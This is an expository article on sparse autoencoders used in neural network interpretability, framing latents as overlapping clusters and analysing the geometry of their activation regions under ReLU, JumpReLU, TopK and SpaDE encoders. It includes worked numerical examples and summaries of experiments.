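# Sparse autoencoders as clustering: where latents fire, how their regions overlap, and what this means for interpretation

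## Sparse autoencoders, clusters and the question of membership

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each state, a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly, as a short list of active units, called latents. Researchers then try to label each latent with what it stands for, such as "Arabic text" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Most of this work concerns language models, but researchers have also trained SAEs on vision and protein models.

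A label like this divides inputs into two groups. If a latent means "Arabic text", it should activate on Arabic inputs and no others, which makes the latent look like a cluster of inputs with a boundary around it. Whether that view is fair depends on what an SAE computes and what its training rewards.

### Neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of $n$ numbers for each token, where $n$ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. This list is the activation vector $x$, a point in an $n$-dimensional activation space.

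The natural first attempt is to read the vector one number at a time, since in many layers each number is the output of a single neuron. This sometimes works, but more often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, and so is hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

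The standard explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space rather than giving it a neuron of its own. The vector for an input is then the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network has more of these directions than it has dimensions. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other. When one concept is present, its direction overlaps a little with many others, so those concepts look slightly present too. This interference is small if only a few concepts occur at a time.

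Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in tiny networks that had to represent five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

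In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) later proved that if at most $s$ of $m$ features are present on any input, then on the order of $s^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ features and read each one back with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the vector's entries). So for a fixed $s$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof also shows that the vector that writes a feature into $x$ can differ from the vector that reads it out, which matters for SAEs. The overlap between each feature's reading vector and every *other* feature's writing vector has to stay near zero.

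*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some features are. The strong version has counterexamples. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. Whether a concept appears to be represented linearly can also depend on how researchers describe it. In a network trained on Othello games, linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

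(Superposition isn't the only way to get a muddled neuron, either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two, for a loss of about 0.7. The muddled neuron wins, with no superposition anywhere.)

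### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition, by finding the directions and working out which few of them make up a given $x$. It has $M$ latents, usually many more than $n$. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. The encoder gives each latent a score, the pre-activation:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

An activation rule turns the scores into latent values $f_i$, most of them zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or fires. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents and a constant vector $c$:

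$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small, on average, over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of latents, with weight $\lambda$. If an SAE had more latents than dimensions and no limit on their use, it could copy $x$ perfectly and we would learn nothing from it.

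Most SAEs in the literature use one of three activation rules. ReLU, the oldest, keeps a score if it is above zero and otherwise outputs zero. With ReLU, $S$ is usually the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). This penalty grows with the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, so the values come out too small. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed JumpReLU, which keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$ that the SAE learns separately for each latent. Their $S$ counts the active latents. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled it up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

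An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on the language model Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies from token to token, whereas TopK keeps it fixed. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant of TopK that lets the number vary. This variant activates only a few latents on the token that marks the start of a text, where there is little to represent.

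### One token, worked through

This example uses an invented SAE, with invented labels, that has five latents on a three-dimensional activation space. The token "Paris" has the vector $x = (2, 1, 0)$. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, every $b_i$ is −0.1, and $c$ is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Score | ReLU | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | TopK, k = 2 |
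|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "cities" | (1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 "France" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 "cooking" | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 "airports" | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 "grammar" | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of latent 4, for instance, is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.3. Under ReLU three latents fire, and the reconstruction is 1.9 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (2.08, 0.66, 0), with a squared error of about 0.12. JumpReLU drops latent 4, which changes the reconstruction to (1.9, 0.9, 0) and reduces the error to 0.02. The SAE does better with fewer latents here because the 0.3 was only interference from the "cities" direction. TopK with $k$ = 2 keeps the same two latents as JumpReLU, while $k$ = 3 would also keep latent 4 ("airports") and $k$ = 1 would drop "France".

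Lowering latent 4's bias from −0.1 to −0.4 would also silence it under ReLU, but its value would then be 0.3 lower on every token where it should fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore argue for a separate threshold, which determines whether a latent fires without changing how strongly it fires.

So does "Paris" belong with the airports? Under ReLU, slightly. Under JumpReLU, no. The vector is the same both times.

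In a real network, unlike an invented example, nobody knows which directions went into $x$, and the latents are at best a good guess. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think that good guesses are possible: if the true features occur in rich enough combinations, any other dictionary of directions that efficiently balances its size against the length of its descriptions must, on some input, use at least twice as many directions. The condition matters because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. And according to *A is for Absorption* (2024), even when features are linear and sparse, an SAE fails to recover them if they form a hierarchy, and some of its latents fail to fire in seemingly arbitrary cases.

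### Clusters, and kinds of membership

Clustering, which is older than sparse autoencoders, sorts points into groups by similarity. The standard method, k-means, starts with $k$ points as centroids. It assigns every data point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, with data points at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, $k = 2$ and starting centroids at 1 and 2, the first pass gives the groups {1} and {2, 9, 10}, whose means are 1 and 7. The point at 2 is now nearer to the first centroid, so it joins the first group. The means become 1.5 and 9.5, and the method stops because another pass would change nothing.

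Membership here is hard, meaning each point is in exactly one cluster. In overlapping clustering, a point is either in or out of each cluster, so it can be in several or none. With graded membership, a point belongs to each cluster to some degree, so it might be 70% in one and 30% in another.

An SAE's latents overlap, since "Paris" activates both the "cities" latent and the "France" latent. Their activation values are somewhat like degrees of membership, 1.9 for one and 0.9 for the other. But the values do not add up to one, and 0.9 on one latent may not indicate the same degree of membership as 0.9 on another.

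The $k$ in TopK is the number of latents active on each input, not the number of clusters as in k-means. The SAE's nearest equivalent to the number of clusters is $M$, its total number of latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 therefore resembles 65,000 clusters with each token in about 80 of them. With $k = 1$, TopK comes close to k-means, because each input then activates only one latent, much as k-means assigns each point to one cluster.

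*SAEs you can see* tests that case on artificial points in the plane. It first recodes each point by its distances to 100 fixed anchor points, then trains TopK SAEs with $k$ = 1 and as many latents as there are true clusters. It counts a point as a member of cluster N if latent N fires on it. On five well-separated blobs, the typical run sorts the points almost perfectly. On irregularly shaped blobs, some points near the fringes are assigned to the wrong cluster.

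Clusters in language are more complicated than blobs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a "cat" region forms in a network: different cats all score highly on furriness, pointy ears and many other directions, so their vectors end up near one another. A cluster like this depends on many directions, while a single latent has only one.

### A latent as a yes/no test

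Suppose someone uses a latent to test for a concept, and takes firing as a yes. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

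Suppose the concept applies to 200 inputs and the latent fires on 100, of which 90 are examples of the concept. Precision is 0.9, recall is 0.45 and F1 is 0.6. Anyone who looks only at the inputs where the latent fires will see the high precision but not the 110 examples it missed.

Both measures require a list of what belongs to the concept, and for most concepts people could disagree about what to include. *A Is for Absorption* avoids this problem by testing latents on the first letters of tokens, where spelling determines which tokens belong.

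Some papers reverse the comparison and score a written explanation by how well it predicts the latent's firing, which swaps precision and recall. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an explanation that covers every "stop". The explanation has good recall but poor precision as a predictor of the feature, and the reverse is true when the feature is used as a test for "stop".

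Researchers usually label a latent by collecting inputs that activate it strongly and asking what they share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This definition treats the latent as a set of inputs, but the training loss doesn't specify such a set. It rewards a latent for helping to reconstruct vectors with few active latents. By the derivation of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a JumpReLU threshold settles where firing reduces the error by $\lambda$, the penalty for one more active latent, on average over the inputs that score exactly at the threshold. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful latents either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k$ = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly and have no structure worth studying. Which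 inputs does a latent pick out, and how often do they match its label?

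## Where a single latent fires

A latent's activation region is the set of all activation vectors $x$ on which it fires. The region's boundary is the surface where the latent switches between active and silent. The activation rule determines what shapes the region can have, and under ReLU and JumpReLU the shape is simple.

### One side of a flat boundary

Under ReLU, latent $i$ fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$. The vectors for which this sum is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The activation region is the half-space on one side of this boundary. The encoder direction $w_i$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the region, and the bias $b_i$ shifts the boundary towards or away from the origin.

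The score also gives the distance from $x$ to the boundary. Moving $x$ one unit along $w_i$ raises the score by $\lVert w_i \rVert$, the length of $w_i$, so the distance is

$$\frac{w_i \cdot x + b_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}$$

with a negative result if $x$ is on the silent side. The division matters. If training doubled both $w_i$ and $b_i$, the boundary would stay where it was while every activation value doubled (the decoder direction could halve to compensate). This is one reason why 0.9 on one latent and 0.9 on another may not mean the same degree of membership.

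Under JumpReLU, the latent fires when its score exceeds $\theta_i$, so the input's signed distance from the boundary becomes $(w_i \cdot x + b_i - \theta_i)/\lVert w_i \rVert$. The threshold shifts the boundary by $\theta_i / \lVert w_i \rVert$ along $w_i$, so the region is still a half-space. In the "Paris" example, the "airports" latent has an encoder direction of length 1 and a score of 0.3. "Paris" is 0.3 inside the region under ReLU, but 0.2 outside it under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

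The two rules differ more in the values they produce near the boundary. A ReLU latent's value is a multiple of the distance from its boundary, so lowering the bias to stop a latent firing on some inputs also reduces its value on all the others. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example with a single feature measured along its own direction. The best reconstruction of inputs that have the feature needs a boundary at 0, but the latent then fires on half of the inputs that lack it. A boundary at 1 excludes most of those, but the feature's strength is then measured from 1, which distorts the reconstruction even after rescaling. Under JumpReLU, the latent's value on an input just inside the region is about $\theta_i$ rather than near zero.

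A half-space has no centre comparable to the centroid of a k-means cluster. From any vector in the region, one can move along $w_i$ forever without leaving it, and the activation keeps growing. The input with the highest activation is the one furthest from the boundary, and it could be a very unusual member of the region.

Moving a vector at right angles to $w_i$ doesn't change its score. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 999 independent directions have this property, so two vectors can have the same score and be far apart. A high activation guarantees a large component along $w_i$ but doesn't determine the rest of the vector.

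Half-spaces are more useful than they sound because real activation vectors don't fill the space. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish between matching a concept on the data and matching it across the whole space. A region that contains the right data points and no others may still include large areas where no data falls, which is harmless until a new input lands there.

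A half-space can look local on the data. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a ReLU latent has a unit encoder direction that points at Wednesday. With a bias of −0.8, it fires only on Wednesday. With a bias of −0.5, it fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAE latents often behave as localized detectors on curved structures like this, each responding to a limited range of a concept's values. In this example, the range is limited because the days lie on a circle. The half-space itself is unbounded, so if the Wednesday vector were ten times as long, the latent would fire more strongly than it does on any real day.

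### The encoder direction and the decoder direction

The decoder direction $d_i$ does not appear in these formulas. It determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction once it has fired, but does not affect whether it fires. Yet researchers often inspect the decoder direction to learn what a latent represents. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, describe an SAE's features as the rows of its decoder.

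This wouldn't matter if the two directions were always equal. They often start out equal, and in the experiments described below, each decoder direction matches its encoder direction at the start of training, but both can then change freely. Letting them differ can help a latent track one feature without firing on another. Suppose a latent should track a feature with direction (1, 0) but not one with direction (0.6, 0.8). It should write (1, 0), but to avoid firing on the second feature, it needs an encoder direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (1, −0.75), which is about 37 degrees away from (1, 0).

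An input with only the first feature, at strength 1, is $x$ = (1, 0). With the bias at zero, the latent's score for this input is 1. An input with only the second feature, at strength 5, is $x$ = (3, 4), and its score is 3 − 3 = 0, so the latent correctly does not fire. If we used the decoder direction as the test instead, the scores would be 1 and 3, which reverses the order.

Garg and colleagues rely on this same distinction between reading and writing vectors in their proof about storing features. Zhang and colleagues draw it for SAEs, noting that the vectors perpendicular to the boundaries need not equal the decoder directions. Two latents with similar decoder directions write similar things, but whether they fire on similar inputs depends on their encoder directions and biases.

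### When latents compete

Under TopK, a latent fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest and, in most implementations, also positive. Whether it fires therefore depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own.

In the "Paris" example with $k = 1$, "cities" scores 1.9 and "France" scores 0.9, so "France" doesn't fire. If the first entry of the vector is 0.5 instead of 2, "France" still scores 0.9, because its encoder direction is zero in that entry, but "cities" drops to 0.4 and "France" fires. Zhang and colleagues use the term rank interference for cases where higher-scoring latents keep a latent with a positive score from firing. This lowers the latent's recall when the input belongs to its concept and raises its precision when it doesn't.

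Latents $i$ and $j$ swap places in the ranking where their scores are equal:

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (b_i - b_j) = 0$$

This boundary is also flat, but it is perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$, the difference between the two encoder directions. So even the encoder direction of a TopK latent isn't enough to determine where the latent stops firing unless one also knows the competing latents. The distance from $x$ to this boundary is $(z_i - z_j)/\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$. With $k = 1$, "Paris" is about 0.71 from the boundary where "France" replaces "cities", and 1.9 from the ReLU boundary of "cities".

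*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a TopK encoder without biases, the resulting activation region is a "union of hyperpyramids". Each piece of the union contains the vectors on which a particular set of $k$ latents scores highest. Each of these $k$ latents must score at least as high as each of the other $M - k$, which gives $k(M - k)$ flat boundaries. Without biases, every score is zero at the origin, so all of these boundaries pass through it. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number scales every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so each piece contains every positive multiple of its vectors.

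In two dimensions, a piece like this is a slice of an infinitely large pie. In three, it is a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base, and in more dimensions it is a hyperpyramid. A latent's activation region is the union of the pieces for all the winning sets that include it. With five latents and $k = 2$, six comparisons define each piece, and each latent belongs to four possible winning sets, so its region has at most four pieces. A straight line between two vectors in the region can pass outside it, so the region need not be convex.

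The encoder is often a little more complicated. The TopK formula in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) subtracts a fixed vector from $x$ before computing the scores, which moves the tips of all the pyramids from the origin to that vector. If the latents also have separate biases $b_i$, the boundaries no longer have to meet at a single point, and the pieces are no longer exact pyramids.

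Competition between latents can restrict a latent to a region shaped like a pyramid without a base. Like a half-space, this region has no far edge, but its sides can make it much narrower.

### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues describe all three activation rules as projections. Projecting a point onto a set means finding the nearest point in that set. The ReLU rule projects the list of scores onto the set of lists with no negative entries. The "Paris" scores (1.9, 0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −1.3) become (1.9, 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0), the nearest list with no negative entries.

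TopK uses a smaller set, whose lists have at most $k$ nonzero entries. With $k = 2$, the nearest list is (1.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 1.79. Keeping "airports" instead of "France" would raise the squared distance to 2.51. JumpReLU is the sum of two parts that come from projections, rather than a single projection. The first part is ReLU applied to $z_i - \theta_i$. The second is $\theta_i$ times an on/off switch, and the switch is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

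Seen this way, training an SAE is a nested optimization. The outer problem is to find latent values and decoder directions that reconstruct $x$ well with few latents. The inner problem restricts the latent values to those the encoder's projection can produce. An SAE can therefore miss a good sparse description of $x$ even when its decoder has all the right directions.

The restriction is also an assumption about the data. A latent fires on one concept and nothing else only if its activation region contains that concept's vectors and excludes all others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents can do this only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide it from everything else. A TopK latent can do it only if the concept occupies a different range of angles from other concepts.

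TopK also assumes that all concepts have about the same intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a concept's vectors vary. It reconstructs each input from $k$ decoder directions. With $k = 8$, a concept that varies in 30 directions gets too few latents, and one that varies in two gets more than it needs. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more latents for one concept than for another.

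There is some evidence that real networks violate both kinds of assumption. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work on "onion" features, which depend on a vector's magnitude as well as its direction. They also note that earlier work found truth along a single dimension, whereas the days of the week take two.

SAE latents still fire on concepts outside their geometric bounds, but they also fire on neighbouring concepts. The experiments in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, support this, although the paper makes the stronger claim that a latent will never activate for a concept outside its bounds. The argument is about individual latents, so it leaves open whether several together can isolate a concept that none can isolate alone.

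### Regions around prototypes

If the shape of the region is the problem, one remedy is to change the encoder. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), in which each $w_i$ is a prototype, a *point* in activation space, where other encoders use a direction. A latent's score depends on how close $x$ is to its prototype:

$$z_i = -\lambda \lVert x - w_i \rVert^2$$

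Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that the SAE learns, separate from the penalty weight in the training loss. The activation rule is sparsemax, which projects the scores onto the set of lists whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. It subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the results add up to one. Scores far below the highest one become zero. A larger $\lambda$ spreads the scores out and leaves fewer latents active.

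In a one-dimensional space with prototypes at 0, 1 and 4, and $\lambda = 1$, an input at 0.3 has scores of −0.09, −0.49 and −13.69. Subtracting −0.79 from each gives 0.70, 0.30 and −12.90, so the latent values are 0.70, 0.30 and 0. An input at 4 activates only the third latent, with a value of 1.

The middle latent fires on everything between 0 and about 2.67, so its region has an edge on each side of the prototype. A ReLU latent on the same line could only fire on everything to the right of some point or everything to the left. The first latent in this example fires on everything below 1, and the third fires on everything above about 2.33. At least one region must be unbounded, because the values add up to one, which means every possible vector makes at least one latent fire, and a finite number of bounded regions can't cover an infinite space. A SpaDE region is local where other prototypes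 surround it, while the outermost regions are unbounded, although their latents' values never exceed 1.

The boundaries are still flat, even though the formula squares the distance. The squared distance expands to $\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2 w_i \cdot x + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every latent, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change sparsemax's output, so the output depends only on the other two terms, a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. Hindupur and colleagues show that SpaDE is exactly equivalent to a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases depend on which latents are active. Each latent's activation region is a union of convex polytopes (flat-sided shapes) near its prototype.

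SpaDE's training loss penalizes the squared distance between $x$ and each active prototype, weighted by the latent's value. This pulls the prototypes towards the data. Because of this penalty, and because the latents' values add up to one, SpaDE resembles soft clustering more than the other SAEs do.

### Testing the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues compared ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE on four kinds of data. They counted a latent as firing when its activation exceeded $10^{-6}$ and used F1 to measure how well its firing matched a concept. They report scores for only the best few latents for each concept, which makes every method look better and reveals little about the remaining latents.

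The first dataset has six round Gaussian clusters in the plane, each standing for a concept. Their centres are 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternating between distances of 1 and 3. Each cluster has a million points, and each SAE has 128 latents. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the other five. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle that the three outer ones form, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

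ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than about 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it covers the whole inner cluster and two others of equal size, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of one third. With the right tilt, a half-plane can cover the inner cluster and only one outer neighbour, for an F1 of about 0.67. The shape of the region therefore explains why these latents fell short of 1, but not why they fell short of 0.67.

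TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, though its best latent captured the outer one quite well. SpaDE scored 1 on both. Grouping the data points by the similarity of their latent values merged three of the six clusters into one for ReLU and JumpReLU. For SpaDE, it kept all six apart but split one of them in two.

The comparison is slightly unfair to TopK, because the smallest $k$ tested was 4 and the data has only two dimensions. When allowed many active latents, TopK reconstructed the points better than any other SAE by using just two latents as coordinate axes. These coordinates describe a point's position well but give no information about which cluster it is in.

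Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar test with eight separate clusters in the plane. A single ReLU latent could match an outlying cluster perfectly, with an F1 of 1. On a cluster surrounded by others, the best single latent scored 0.405 in a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 9 and 0.441 in a TopK SAE with an L0 of 7. However, the best single latent in that same ReLU SAE scored only 0.475 on the easy cluster, because the boundaries learned in training were elsewhere, even though a half-space could have separated that cluster from the rest.

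The second experiment by Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumption about dimensions. They generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 and equal total variance, and trained SAEs with 512 latents. They measured reconstruction error as a share of each cluster's variance, so always predicting the cluster's mean would score 100%. TopK got below 20% on a cluster only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this took $k = 8$. The other three SAEs stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents on each cluster as the cluster had dimensions.

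This is a failure of reconstruction, and it doesn't show that TopK latents fire on the wrong inputs. The researchers tested TopK with the same $k$ for every input, but not BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained a very small language model, a two-layer transformer, on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar with subject-verb-object order. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on its 128-dimensional activation vectors. The concepts were parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best sparsity level varied by part of speech. TopK needed different values of $k$ to reconstruct different parts of speech well. If anything, the comparison favoured the older methods, because the researchers tuned those methods but gave SpaDE the penalty weight that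 had worked on the Gaussian clusters.

The fourth experiment used DINOv2, a vision model, on Imagenette, which has ten classes of about 1,500 photographs each. DINOv2 produces 261 tokens per image, and the SAEs had 200 latents. SpaDE had the best-matching latents in every class and reached an F1 of 1 on four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. Some of its latents responded to parts of objects, such as a dog's ears or a fish's fins. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied by class, which the researchers take to mean that some classes are closer to linearly separable than others. In all four SAEs, latents that responded to different classes still fired together, but in SpaDE only certain pairs did.

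Competition between latents may help more on real data than the first experiment suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on embeddings of Imagenette photographs from a newer model, DINOv3, and on embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews. For 12 of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings), the highest F1 they found in either kind of SAE came from a single TopK latent. They attribute this to competition, which can add boundaries to the region where a TopK latent fires, so that one latent can capture a concept that would otherwise take several half-spaces. This makes interpretation harder, because a latent that looks self-contained may depend on many others.

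Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an illustration of their argument and don't claim that it is the best SAE for every purpose. It works well if Euclidean distance separates concepts, but otherwise its latents can mix concepts, as other SAEs' latents can. If training makes SpaDE too sparse, its latents can also capture only special cases of a concept, as may have happened with the cluster it split in two. The evidence comes from synthetic points, a two-layer transformer and one vision model, so it is unclear how well SpaDE would work on a large language model.

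Hindupur and colleagues also tested only mutually exclusive concepts. Each point came from one Gaussian cluster, and each photograph belonged to one class. They expect their argument about assumptions to hold when concepts overlap, but note that latents may then fire together in a different pattern. For example, "Paris" is both a city and a part of France. In SpaDE the latents' values add up to one, so a strong response from a "cities" latent would leave less for a "France" latent.

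## How overlapping regions divide activation space

An SAE has thousands of latents, and each adds a boundary to activation space. Together, these boundaries divide the space into an enormous number of pieces.

A cell is the set of all activation vectors that switch on exactly the same latents. Each vector is in exactly one cell, even if it is in the activation regions of 80 different latents.

### Three latents in the plane

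An invented SAE with three latents on a two-dimensional activation space is small enough to work through completely. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two entries of the activation vector $x$. The scores are:

$$z_1 = x_1 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 - 1, \qquad z_3 = 3 - x_1 - x_2$$

This table lists which latents fire on seven vectors. Under TopK, a latent with a negative score does not fire, even if that score is among the $k$ highest.

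| Vector | Scores $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | ReLU | TopK, k = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −0.5, −1, 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 0.5) | 3, −0.5, −1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 4) | −0.5, 3, −1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1.5, 1, −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.5, −1, 1.5 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 3 |
| (0, 1.5) | −1, 0.5, 1.5 | 2 and 3 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| (1.3, 1.2) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 3 |

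Under ReLU, the boundaries are the lines $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. They enclose a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and all three latents fire inside it. Six unbounded cells surround the triangle, for a total of seven, one for each row of the table.

Three latents have eight possible on/off patterns, but the pattern in which none of them fires is missing. The three scores always add up to 1, so at least one of them must be positive.

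### Counting the cells

The number seven follows from a general rule. Suppose we draw lines in a plane one at a time, with no two parallel and no three meeting at one point. If there are already $m$ lines, a new line crosses each of them once, and the crossings divide it into $m + 1$ pieces. Each piece splits one existing cell in two, so the new line adds $m + 1$ cells. The number of cells therefore grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on.

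The same argument works in $n$ dimensions, with hyperplanes in place of lines. If the boundaries of $M$ ReLU latents are in general position (the equivalent of no parallel lines and no triple crossings), the number of cells is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i}$$

where $\binom{M}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ latents out of $M$. With $M = 3$ and $n = 2$, this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When $M$ is no larger than $n$, the sum equals $2^M$, so every pattern occurs somewhere. When $M$ exceeds $n$, the sum is smaller than $2^M$ and some patterns are impossible. JumpReLU follows the same rule because its thresholds only shift the boundaries.

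Boundaries in special positions give fewer cells. If all the biases in the example were zero, the three lines would cross at the origin and divide the plane into six slices, with no triangle in the middle. Hindupur and colleagues prove that a ReLU SAE without biases has only unbounded cells, each with a single corner at the origin. Biases let cells have several corners and lie anywhere in the space.

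In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 2,304-dimensional activation vectors from the language model Gemma-2-2B. In that many dimensions, 4,096 boundaries in general position make about $10^{1233}$ cells, compared with about 8.4 million for 4,096 lines in the plane.

That is almost exactly $2^{4096}$. The limited number of dimensions rules out fewer than one pattern in $10^{15}$, so $M$ exceeding $n$ has little effect for an SAE of this size but a large effect for wider ones. With 65,536 latents on the same vectors, there would be about $10^{4331}$ cells but about $10^{19728}$ patterns, so nearly every pattern would be impossible.

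TopK directly limits the number of possible activation patterns to $\binom{M}{k}$, the number of ways to select $k$ of the $M$ latents. For the SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 320$, one of the values that Budd and colleagues tested, the limit is about $10^{486}$.

The actual number can be lower, because some sets of latents may not have the highest scores for any input. Suppose the three-latent example had a fourth latent whose score was always the average of $z_1$ and $z_2$, minus 0.1. At least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ would always be higher than this score, so with $k = 1$ the fourth latent would never fire. With $k = 2$ it would fire on some inputs, such as (10, 2), where the scores are 9, 1, −9 and 4.9.

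### Competition in the three-latent example

With $k = 1$, the plane divides into three wedges that meet at (4/3, 4/3), where all three scores are 1/3. Latent 1's wedge borders latent 2's along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where their scores are equal, and borders latent 3's along $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. The highest score is always at least 1/3, so the rule that silences latents with negative scores has no effect here.

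With $k = 2$, competition makes no difference outside the ReLU triangle, because at most two scores are positive there. Inside the triangle all three are positive, so the latent with the lowest score does not fire. Latent 1 has the lowest score in a smaller triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (4/3, 4/3).

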